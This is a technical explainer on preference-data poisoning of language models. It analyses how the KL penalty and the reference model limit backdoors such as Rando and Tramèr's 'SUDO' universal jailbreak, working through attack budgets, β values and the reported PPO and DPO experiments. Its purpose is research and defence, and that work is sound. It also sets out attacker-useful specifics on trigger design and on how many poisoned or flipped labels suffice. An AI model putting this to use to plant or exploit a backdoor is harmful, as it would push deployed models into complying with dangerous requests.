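# How KL penalties and reference models affect backdoors planted through poisoned preference data

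## How does a poisoned preference reach the model, and where does the KL penalty act?

In preference poisoning, an attacker tampers with the comparisons that teach a language model which of two answers people prefer, for example by working as one of the annotators who make them. Some attacks aim to degrade the model generally. Others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden in ordinary use and appears when a prompt contains a trigger, a string of characters the attacker chose in advance. In its review of earlier work, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists a theoretical analysis and seven papers that demonstrate preference poisoning experimentally.

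Most preference training also penalises the model for drifting away from a fixed earlier copy of itself, the reference model. The drift is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers adopted this KL penalty for reasons unrelated to attackers, but it can also limit backdoors, because a model that starts clean has to drift to acquire one. A penalty strong enough to prevent all drift would keep every backdoor out, but it would also make training useless. What a weaker penalty can do depends on where it enters the process, which is easiest to see by following a single poisoned comparison through training.

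### One poisoned pair

Developers build a chat model in stages. They pretrain it on a large body of text, train it on examples of the kind of responses they want (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then train it on preferences. For this last stage, whose classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response an annotator chose and which they rejected.

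*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the attack with a prompt asking what tools are needed to break into a house. One response refuses, and the other suggests a screwdriver. An honest annotator looking for the more harmless answer picks the refusal. The attacker adds the trigger to the end of the prompt and marks the screwdriver response as better. Rando and Tramèr (2023) used the same design in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, with the trigger "SUDO", after the computer command that grants a user full privileges. They wanted a universal backdoor that would make the model comply with any harmful request, even on topics that no poisoned pair had covered.

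The poisoning rate is the share of preference pairs that the attacker has altered or added. Both groups simulated their attacks on the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness portion of a public dataset from Anthropic. A rate of 0.5% therefore means roughly 212 poisoned pairs, and a rate of 5% means roughly 2,100.

Attackers differ in how they can alter the preference data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes label flipping, where the attacker can only reverse the labels on existing pairs, from data injection, where the attacker adds new pairs. A trigger attack needs more than label flipping, because someone has to write the trigger into the prompt. The trigger doesn't have to be one fixed string. *GREAT* (2025) studies backdoors that also respond to triggers absent from the training data.

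Such pairs are hard to screen out. Rando and Tramèr point out that harmlessness data contain harmful requests by design, so a filter cannot simply delete them. Honest annotators also disagree often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a few hundred reversed labels may not stand out.

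### Through a reward model and PPO

On the older of the two routes, the poisoned pair first enters the training data of a separate network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually fit this network with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2 means that the annotator picks A about 88% of the time.

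Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

Suppose the reward model already favours the refusal in the burglary example by a margin of 2. Reversing the label raises the loss on that pair from 0.13 to 2.13 and makes its gradient with respect to the margin about seven times as large. The many clean pairs still train the model to prefer refusals when the trigger is missing. A reward model can fit both kinds of pair by preferring refusals except after "SUDO". Rando and Tramèr's reward models learned roughly this rule. They kept their accuracy on clean prompts, but their rankings on triggered prompts tended to reverse.

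The KL penalty plays no part in training the reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that most reward models have no regularisation beyond the loss itself. Raising the penalty therefore does nothing to stop the reward model from learning the trigger. Any protection it offers has to come in the next step, when the policy is trained.

In that step, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains the language model against the reward model. The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. The attacker has lost most of their influence by this stage because they can neither write nor label the responses. Rando and Tramèr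 also had to assume that developers would reuse the annotators' prompts, including the triggers, during this training. For the backdoor to take hold, the policy must itself produce harmful answers to triggered prompts often enough for the poisoned reward to reinforce them. Transfer is the passage of a backdoor from poisoned data, or from a reward model trained on them, into the policy's own outputs, and it is far from automatic on this route.

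PPO does not maximise the reward alone. The standard objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy || reference),

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy has written, and E denotes an average over both. The first term favours responses that the reward model scores highly. After poisoning, these include harmful answers to triggered prompts. The second term favours a policy whose responses the reference model would also have been likely to give. The reference model is usually the SFT model, which is also where the policy starts. The weight β is the KL coefficient, and a higher value holds the policy more tightly. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations usually spread the penalty over the individual tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), while the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response.

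KL divergence itself is an average log-ratio. For each response the policy might give, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability, then average over responses in proportion to how often the policy gives them. A coin is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the reference be a fair coin and the policy a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then

KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats,

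the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The measure depends heavily on what the reference does. If the reference coin lands heads only 1% of the time, a policy with 90% heads is 3.8 nats away, about ten times as far. If heads stands for a harmful answer, the same backdoor costs much more when the reference model almost never gives such answers.

The coefficient β converts KL divergence, measured in nats, into a reward penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a β of 0.1 to train a model to summarise news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At those values, a shift of 3.8 nats reduces the reward by 0.38 and 0.11 units respectively. They had scaled their rewards to a variance of one, so neither penalty would be prohibitive if a poisoned reward model strongly favoured the harmful answer. This coin example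 is only an illustration, and it doesn't show whether PPO would ever find that answer.

### Directly, through DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. For each pair the loss is

−log σ( β · log[policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)] − β · log[policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)] ).

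DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with the learned reward replaced by β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, so the policy serves as its own reward model. The β comes from the same KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises, but DPO has no separate penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, entering through the reference model.

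In the burglary pair, the screwdriver answer is labeled "chosen", so each pass over the data directly raises its probability relative to that of the refusal. The policy does not have to generate the attacker's preferred answer on its own first, because that answer is already in the training set.

Even so, transfer can fail on this route as well, because a model can learn the poisoned pairs without reliably showing the planted behaviour. In a DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models came to prefer the attacker's answer on about 99% of the poisoned training pairs but showed the planted behaviour in only 30% and 7% of held-out tests. A loss that compares two responses can fall without making the harmful one likely in absolute terms, and the paper tentatively offers this as the explanation.

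### What developers use the penalty for

The most visible reason for using the KL penalty is to keep the model's text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue stories in a positive tone. In the samples they published, it answered different openings with the same string of disconnected words, and the sentiment classifier that supplied the reward still rated the output 99.97% likely to be positive. The penalty also makes the model less likely to give the same high-scoring response to every prompt.

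A related reason for the KL penalty is that reward models make mistakes, and a policy optimised hard enough will exploit them. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had people judge summaries from policies trained at a range of KL coefficients. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Staying near the reference keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be right.

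That argument applies poorly to poisoning. An ordinary reward error tends to lie far from the reference, in text the reward model has never seen. A poisoned reward model is wrong about responses it was trained on, which a model much like the reference wrote and the attacker then labelled. Keeping the policy close to the reference therefore does not keep it away from these errors. The KL penalty can only penalize the harmful answer to the extent that the reference model rarely gives it.

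Developers also want to preserve what the model learned in earlier training. Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of older skills closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models (R² = 0.96). If the reference model already refuses dangerous requests, a penalty that limits drift should help preserve that behavior, though those experiments did not involve an attacker.

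KL regularisation can keep a model's text fluent even as the model pursues a badly wrong reward. Ziegler and colleagues describe an accident at OpenAI in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The bug also reversed the sign of the KL term, so training still pushed the model towards natural language. Annotators had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only such text, in fluent prose, whatever the prompt. The run had no trigger and no attacker.

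### Where settings can alter transfer

The size of the KL coefficient, β, in PPO or DPO is one of the developer's choices that affect whether a backdoor gets through. But β is an imperfect guide to how far the finished model has moved from the reference model, which the realised KL measures. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, and in some experiments they adjusted β automatically to keep the KL near a target, such as 6 or 10 nats. Two poisoning experiments that report the same β may therefore have restrained their policies to different degrees.

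The choice of reference checkpoint matters because the KL penalty measures distance only from that model. If the reference already has a tendency towards the backdoor, staying close to it offers little protection. This can happen when the reference is trained on poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr included poisoned examples in their SFT data for simplicity, although they report that the attack also works with clean SFT data. Rafailov and colleagues recommend that developers who lack the original SFT model make a reference by training on the chosen responses in the preference data, some of which are the attacker's if the dataset is poisoned.

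The KL coefficient β sets where the policy would end up if optimisation ran to completion, but real runs stop earlier. At the same β, more epochs (full passes over the training data) or larger steps therefore give a poisoned preference more opportunity to affect the policy. Rando and Tramèr, using PPO, and Pathmanathan and colleagues, using DPO, both saw stronger backdoors after additional epochs.

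Pathmanathan and colleagues also varied beta during the attack and found the model more vulnerable at lower values. Few experiments test this directly, so much of the case for or against the penalty has to rest on derivation and on experiments designed for other purposes. Lambert writes in *Lecture 10* that developers now usually use small fixed coefficients, and that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. The question is therefore whether the penalty restrains a backdoor, and whether the relevant experiments use settings close to those in current practice.

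## How far can a poisoned reward move the policy at a given KL coefficient?

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability that a perfectly optimised policy produces a harmful answer for any poisoned reward, reference model and β. This probability shows how far the penalty lets the policy move. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, and the differences matter for backdoors.

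### The optimum

Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for response y. The objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(y) − β · log[policy(y) / reference(y)].

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this step to rewrite the objective as

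β · log Z − β · KL(policy || optimum),

where

optimum(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the optimum's probabilities add up to one. The policy has no influence on the first term. The second term vanishes only when the policy matches the optimum exactly, so the optimum is the single best policy. To obtain DPO, Rafailov and colleagues solved the same formula for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Given the same preferences, reference model and β, PPO and DPO therefore share an ideal end point.

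Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, a poisoned reward is false evidence, and β sets how much weight each unit of it gets.

Dividing the formula for a harmful answer by the formula for a refusal removes Z:

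policy(harmful) / policy(refusal) = [reference(harmful) / reference(refusal)] · exp(margin/β).

The margin is how much higher the poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer than the refusal. The log-odds of the harmful answer rise by this margin divided by the KL coefficient β.

### A worked example

Suppose that on a triggered prompt the reference model gives the harmful answer with probability 0.001 and otherwise refuses, so the log-odds of the harmful answer start at ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9. Suppose also that the poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points higher than the refusal. The table gives the resulting probability of the harmful answer at several values of β, with a second column for a reference model that gives the harmful answer only once in a million responses.

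| β | Rise in log-odds | Harmful answer, starting from 0.001 | Harmful answer, starting from 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.000007 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 0.29 | 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.999998 | 0.998 |

In the third column, the backdoor goes from rarely working to almost always working as β falls from 0.5 to 0.2. At 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty gives almost no protection against this margin. Refusal would remain more likely than compliance there only if the reference model complied in fewer than about two of every billion responses.

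The example treats all harmful answers as one answer with one reward. In practice there are many, with different rewards. The exponential gives the highest-scoring ones most of the weight, so at low β a few answers that the reward model rates unusually highly can account for most of the backdoor.

### The reward margin and the reference probability

At a given β, the outcome depends on the reward margin and on the probability the reference model gave the harmful answer to begin with. The two answers become equally likely when

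margin = β · ln[reference(refusal) / reference(harmful)].

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) derive this condition in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* because they want trained models to give a wider variety of good answers. They raise the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, and an attacker needs the same adjustment for a bad answer. GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that if two responses have equal rewards, training keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, however low β is, so a loose penalty cannot by itself install a backdoor that the reward model failed to learn.

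The β at which the odds become even is directly proportional to the margin, but it depends on the reference probability only through its logarithm. Making the reference model a thousand times less likely to comply, from 0.001 to 0.000001, halves this β from 0.29 to 0.14. The attacker can cancel that improvement by doubling the margin. At a β of 0.2, the same change to the reference model cuts the probability of a harmful response from 96% to 2%, but at 0.1 it makes almost no difference.

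How far the policy moves depends only on the ratio of the reward margin to β, so a β value has to be read alongside the scale of the rewards. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, it needs twice the β to keep the policy equally close to the reference model. Readers can therefore reliably compare the β in a poisoning experiment with the β in another training run only if they know how the rewards were scaled in both.

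In principle, a reference model could rule out a response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model supports, and a response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero. This protection rarely applies because language models ordinarily give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability.

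The formula also assumes that the reference model stays fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that optimising k times, using each round's result as the next round's reference, reaches the same optimum as optimising once at β/k. In the worked example, five such rounds at β = 0.5 would raise the probability of the harmful answer from 0.001 to nearly 1.

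### How strongly the labels must favour the attacker

We can also start from the backdoor the attacker wants and calculate the labels needed to produce it. Raising the harmful answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.999 increases its log-odds by 13.8, which requires a reward margin of 13.8 · β. The Bradley–Terry model converts that margin into a label probability, which is the share of triggered comparisons the harmful answer must win.

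| β | Margin needed | Label probability needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

At a KL coefficient (β) of 0.1, the attack works even if a fifth of the labels on triggered pairs contradict it. At a β of 1, just two contradictory labels per million would keep the margin below what the attacker needs.

A β of 1 doesn't make the backdoor impossible, but it forces the attacker to make the reward model extremely confident about triggered pairs. The attacker may manage this because honest annotators have no reason to use the trigger, so every triggered pair in the dataset may come from the attacker, with unanimous labels. The reward model's loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and the margin stops growing only when training stops or some other form of regularisation limits it. The calculation also doesn't cover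 heavy-tailed reward errors, the subject of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where a KL penalty can fail for a different reason.

The same label probabilities apply to DPO's ideal solution, although real DPO runs can stop well short of it or overshoot it.

### A fixed coefficient and a target on average KL

With a fixed β, the objective is an average of separate objectives, one for each prompt, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* notes in its proof. An ideal learner optimizes each of them independently, so the backdoor's KL penalty on a triggered prompt is the same whether triggers are common or rare. In the worked example, switching completely from refusal to the harmful answer produces a KL divergence of ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 reward units, well below the reward margin of 2. At a β of 1, it is 6.9 units, which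 exceeds the margin, so a complete switch would lower the objective.

Developers often watch the KL averaged over all prompts, and some train towards a target for it. A backdoor barely changes this average. If 5% of training prompts carry the trigger, a complete backdoor adds only about 0.35 nats, and if 0.5% do, it adds about 0.035. Both amounts are small compared with the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set. The average KL can therefore look normal even when the policy has moved as far as it can on triggered prompts.

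A KL target can also loosen the penalty on triggered prompts. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used compares the current average KL with the target and raises or lowers β by at most 2% at each update. The same β applies to every prompt, but its value depends largely on the ordinary ones. If the rewards on ordinary prompts barely move the policy, average KL stays below the target and the controller keeps lowering β, which also weakens the penalty on triggered prompts. This follows from the controller's formula, but Ziegler and colleagues were not studying attacks and did not test it.

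### How many poisoned pairs the attacker needs

The worked example takes a margin as given and doesn't cover what an attacker must do to produce it. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many preference pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset to make the learner adopt a chosen target policy. The target can be any policy in the class they study, so their analysis isn't specific to backdoors.

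Their proofs assume a simplified learner and a strong attacker. The reward is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of the prompt and response. The policies are log-linear, so a response's log-probability is also a weighted sum of features, up to a constant for each prompt. The learner finds the exact optimum. The attacker knows the whole set-up and can write a pair of responses whose features differ in any way the attack requires.

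Nika and colleagues first show that the KL penalty never makes the attack impossible in this setting. Given a reference model that assigns every response some probability, the reward

r(y) = β · log[target(y) / reference(y)]

makes the target policy optimal at any positive β, provided that the reward model's features are rich enough to express it. This is the backwards calculation in general form. Ten times the β calls for ten times the reward.

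For RLHF with a KL penalty, their main theorem gives a number of added pairs that is enough for the attack. When each prompt gets a single response, the number is of the order of

A · β² · [KL(target || reference) − tolerance]² + B · n,

where n is the number of clean pairs, the tolerance is how far the result may fall from the target, and A and B depend on the features. (The last line of the published proof has n² where the theorem has n.) The first term grows with the square of β and with the square of the target's excess distance from the reference model. The second term contains no β at all, so with a large clean dataset and a small β, changing the coefficient hardly changes the bound.

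This is an upper bound on the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs. Fewer pairs may also be enough, so a developer cannot use the bound to certify any value of β as safe.

The β² scaling depends on the reward model's weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which limits what developers can take from it. With no clean data, the bound is the squared size of the reward weights, multiplied by the strength of the weight decay and divided by a constant of about 0.28. It scales with β² because the weights have to grow in proportion to β. But Lambert observes that most reward models have no regularisation beyond the loss, and without weight decay this bound shrinks to almost nothing. A companion bound for datasets with clean pairs has a term that remains without weight decay, and that term grows in proportion to β times the number of clean pairs. Even this may overstate how hard it is to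 plant a backdoor, because clean pairs counteract the attack only through features they share with triggered pairs.

These theorems measure distance as an average over prompts, so, like average KL, it can be small even when two policies behave very differently on rare prompts. If the trigger appears on 5% of prompts, a policy without any backdoor differs from the backdoored target by only 0.1 on the paper's measure, where the maximum is 2. A guarantee that the trained policy is close to the target therefore rules out a policy without the backdoor only if the tolerance is below 0.1.

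For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound, a number of pairs below which the attack must fail. It is roughly

(λ / 0.28) · (distance − √tolerance)² − n,

where the distance is between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference model, and λ is the strength of a separate regulariser. There is no β in this bound. It does appear in their upper bound for DPO, multiplied by the number of clean pairs. Comparing the two methods, they conclude that the farther the target lies from the reference model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference relative to RLHF.

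That conclusion depends on λ, which in Nika and colleagues' version of DPO weights an extra term that pulls the policy's parameters towards those of the reference model. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues proposed has no such term. If λ is zero, the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out. Even when λ is above zero, Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only if the target is far enough from the reference or the clean dataset is small. Their result is better evidence for adding the extra term than for the safety of ordinary DPO, and they did not test experimentally whether it holds for real language models.

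### How many labels the attacker must flip

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum number of labels an attacker must flip to reach a given target, assuming the attacker can only flip labels.

When the features are fixed and the reward is linear, the labels affect the trained reward model only through one weighted sum per feature. If a dataset has far more pairs than features, many different sets of labels produce the same sums and therefore the same reward model. The attacker can pick the set that departs least from the honest labels. Kusaka and colleagues show that finding this set is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve, and derive upper and lower bounds on the size of that departure. Adding features leaves fewer sets to choose from, so the attacker must change the labels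 at least as much as with fewer features.

The KL parameter τ affects that optimisation only through an earlier step, the optimal-policy formula that connects the attacker's target policy to the reward it requires. A tighter penalty requires larger reward margins, so the label probabilities must be closer to 0 or 1, which takes more flips.

How many more labels the attacker has to flip depends on the data, but the label probabilities in the table above give a sense of scale. Suppose a group of prompts shares no features with the rest of the data, so that no other pairs influence its rewards, and honest annotators always prefer the refusal. To raise the probability of the harmful answer from 0.001 to 0.999 on these prompts, the attacker has to flip 80% of the labels at a β of 0.1 and practically all of them at a β of 1. Raising β tenfold therefore increases the number of flips by only about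 a quarter. At a β above 1, there are no labels left to flip, and the outcome depends on how large a margin the reward model learns from unanimous labels.

Kusaka and colleagues tested their method with DPO, always at a τ of 0.1, so the experiments don't show what a different value would do. They began with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers, then looked for smaller sets of flips with the same effect. Across three models, the method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs and 20% to 30% fewer on one of about 161,000. It didn't reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the models had more features than there were training pairs. Part of the reduction on the largest dataset came from weakening the attack. For the smallest model, the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%.

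In the theory, the attacker can adjust label probabilities continuously, whereas a real label is either flipped or left alone. The experiments support the claim that redundancy reduces the number of labels an attacker must flip, but the attack had no trigger, so they don't show how many flips a backdoor would need.

### What the idealised calculation leaves out

These results all describe a learner that reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close PPO comes, using a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training episodes, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was still well below the best available at the same KL. Longer training largely closed the gap. This comparison was possible only at modest KL values, because at higher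 ones the reference model almost never produces the continuations that are most likely under the optimal policy.

A training run could look almost finished even if the policy hasn't learned the backdoor at all. The rewritten objective implies that a policy's shortfall equals β times its KL divergence from the optimum. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) also derives this property. In the worked example at a β of 0.1, a policy that still refuses on triggered prompts falls short by 1.3 reward units on each of them. If 5% of all prompts are triggered, the average shortfall is only about 0.07.

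PPO-style methods also optimise surrogates that only approximate the KL-regularised objective (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026). Even with the exact objective, a network may be unable to represent the optimum. For rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that such a network will collapse onto fewer and fewer high-reward answers as β falls. With a poisoned reward, the result could be a few stock harmful answers instead of the varied ones that the formula implies.

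The formula treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. This can work against the attacker, since training the model to refuse on clean prompts also tends to make it refuse on similar prompts with the trigger. It can also help the attacker, because a model that learns to comply with some triggered requests may start to comply with others where the reference model almost never did. The universal backdoor that Rando and Tramèr wanted depends on that kind of spread. The per-prompt calculation leaves out both effects, and β alone doesn't determine which is larger.

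The closed-form optimum ignores exploration, which may be its most serious omission for PPO, because PPO learns only from responses the policy has written. In a run of 2 million responses with the trigger on 5% of prompts, the policy writes 100,000 triggered responses. If it kept the reference model's starting rate of 0.001, about 100 of those would be harmful answers that the poisoned reward could reinforce. At a rate of 0.000001, there would most likely be none. At a β of 0.1, the closed-form optimum gives the harmful answer a probability above 0.99 in both cases. The KL penalty has little to do with the difference in how many harmful answers the policy produces, because training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, where the penalty and its gradient are zero at any β.

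## Is the KL penalty the reason PPO resisted poisoned reward models?

The best-known evidence that PPO resists poisoned preferences comes from Rando and Tramèr. They could corrupt a reward model with 0.5% poisoned data, but they needed about ten times as much to get the backdoor into the policy. Their results suggest that this was due to weak rewards, short training and too few harmful answers for PPO to reinforce, more than to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by varying the KL coefficient under a poisoned reward model.

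### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then used only the harmlessness pairs for the reward model and PPO, and poisoned some of them by adding the trigger and reversing their labels. They tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out pairs, counting how often it gave the higher score to the response the original annotator preferred. The table shows this accuracy when the prompts contained the trigger.

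| Poisoning rate | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 73% and 77% throughout. If the 7B model had reversed all its clean rankings, it would have scored about 27% on triggered prompts. Its accuracy on those prompts fell two-thirds of the way to that level at 0.5% poisoning and more than nine-tenths of the way at 4%.

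They then ran PPO for one epoch, always with a 7B reward model. They generated answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and used a reward model trained on clean data to score how harmful the answers were. They removed the trigger before scoring so it couldn't affect the result. In both policy sizes, the backdoor appeared only at poisoning rates of 5% and above, and it was stronger at 10%. At 4%, PPO did not produce a clear backdoor, even though the reward model was almost fully reversed.

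The attack worked at a 3% poisoning rate when PPO ran for a second epoch, although the backdoor was weaker than the one from a single epoch at 5%. It also worked at 3% when the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, but that backdoor spread little to other topics.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to cope with disagreement among honest annotators. That could explain a reward model that ignored the poisoned labels, but theirs learned the trigger from about 212 pairs, so the resistance must have come from somewhere in the PPO stage.

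### How strong was the penalty?

Rando and Tramèr's pipeline sometimes produced badly formatted or useless text, and they tuned the KL coefficient and the number of training iterations to fix this. They did not vary the coefficient to see how it affected the backdoor, so the value they chose may limit the backdoor strongly or only weakly.

Rando and Tramèr built their experiments on Safe-RLHF, an open-source codebase from the PKU-Alignment research team. Its script for PPO-Lag, a variant of PPO that adds a separate model of how harmful a response is, sets the KL coefficient to 0.01. They used ordinary PPO and did their own tuning, so this is only a rough guide to the coefficient they used.

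A KL coefficient of 0.01 would restrain the policy only weakly. In the earlier example, where the reference model complies with one triggered request in a thousand, the penalty for switching to full compliance would be 0.07 reward units, compared with 0.69 at a coefficient of 0.1.

Rewards in this pipeline vary by much more than that. For a contest in finding hidden triggers, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, trained five LLaMA-2 7B models by the same method, with a 25% poisoning rate to ensure strong backdoors. A clean reward model scored these models' answers 7.6 to 14.9 points lower on average when the prompt included the trigger. If a poisoned reward model favoured harmful answers by even a tenth of that difference, the margin would outweigh the penalty at either coefficient. This inference relies on a clean reward model's scale, and the margins in the original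 experiment may have been smaller.

A second loss term, known as PTX, also restrained the policy. Rando and Tramèr used it during PPO to keep training the policy on ordinary text and preserve its other abilities. PTX pulls the policy towards the example text regardless of the reward model's scores. PKU-Alignment's script gives it a weight of 16 and applies it to a set of instruction-following examples. Lowering the KL coefficient, even to zero, would have left PTX in place, so it would still have limited how far the policy could shift towards higher-reward outputs.

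### What the second epoch suggests

At 3% poisoning, the backdoor appeared after a second epoch with the same reward model and KL coefficient, which is evidence that the penalty wasn't what had blocked it. If the penalty had ruled out the backdoor, the best policy under the penalised objective would still refuse triggered requests, and a second epoch should have brought the policy closer to that optimum. This evidence isn't conclusive, because PPO can overshoot its optimum. The penalty may also have made the policy learn the backdoor more slowly, and it could still have prevented the backdoor at 0.5%, where the reward margins were probably smaller.

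Small margins could explain the gap in two ways. They might have been too small to outweigh the KL penalty, but the second epoch is evidence against this explanation too, since the outcome at the optimum depends on the ratio of margin to β, not on the number of epochs. Small margins also give PPO a weaker signal to learn from, even without a penalty. If that was the cause, more epochs and more poison should both help, as they did.

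The accuracy figures record only which response scored higher, not by how much. Rando and Tramèr did plot the margins, which shifted further in the attacker's favour as the poisoning rate rose, but they normalised the values first, so the plotted margins can't be compared directly with the KL penalty. The test pairs also came from Anthropic's models, whereas during PPO the reward model scores responses written by the LLaMA policy. It could reverse its ranking of the test pairs and still give the policy's responses nearly equal scores.

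If rare exploration or short training explains PPO's resistance, a second epoch should strengthen the backdoor, because it gives the policy more chances to write a harmful answer and more updates when it does. But the number of triggered prompts can't fully explain the backdoor's strength. One epoch at a 5% poisoning rate produced a stronger backdoor than two epochs at 3%, even though it included fewer triggered prompts (2,130 compared with about 2,550). Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. A higher rate makes the reward model more confident and also supplies more triggered prompts, and their experiments always changed the two together.

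The murder experiment has the same problem. Poisoning a single topic gives the policy repeated practice on similar requests, which should help exploration. But the reward model was also closer to full reversal, with an accuracy of 30.2% on triggered pairs against 38.2% for random poisoning at the same rate.

Exploration cannot explain every gap of this kind either. After one epoch of DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned, the models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also failed to act reliably on the preferences they had learned, even though their training data already contained the attacker's answers.

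Slow learning therefore explains the second epoch's results better than a KL penalty that blocked the backdoor outright. The results don't show whether learning was slow because the rewards were weak, because harmful answers were rare, or because one epoch was too short for the model to learn any new behaviour.

### What the policy can already do

Later experiments suggest that the policy's starting behaviour strongly affects whether the attack works. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the same Anthropic harmlessness data, using an ordinary English phrase as the trigger and a fixed KL coefficient of 0.3. When they poisoned 5% of the reward model's data and nothing else, the policy almost never complied with triggered requests after PPO. They then also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in the SFT data, or about 90 examples.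 The combined attack worked on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, but not on Qwen3 1.7B. The poisoned SFT examples alone were not enough, because PPO with a clean reward model removed the behaviour.

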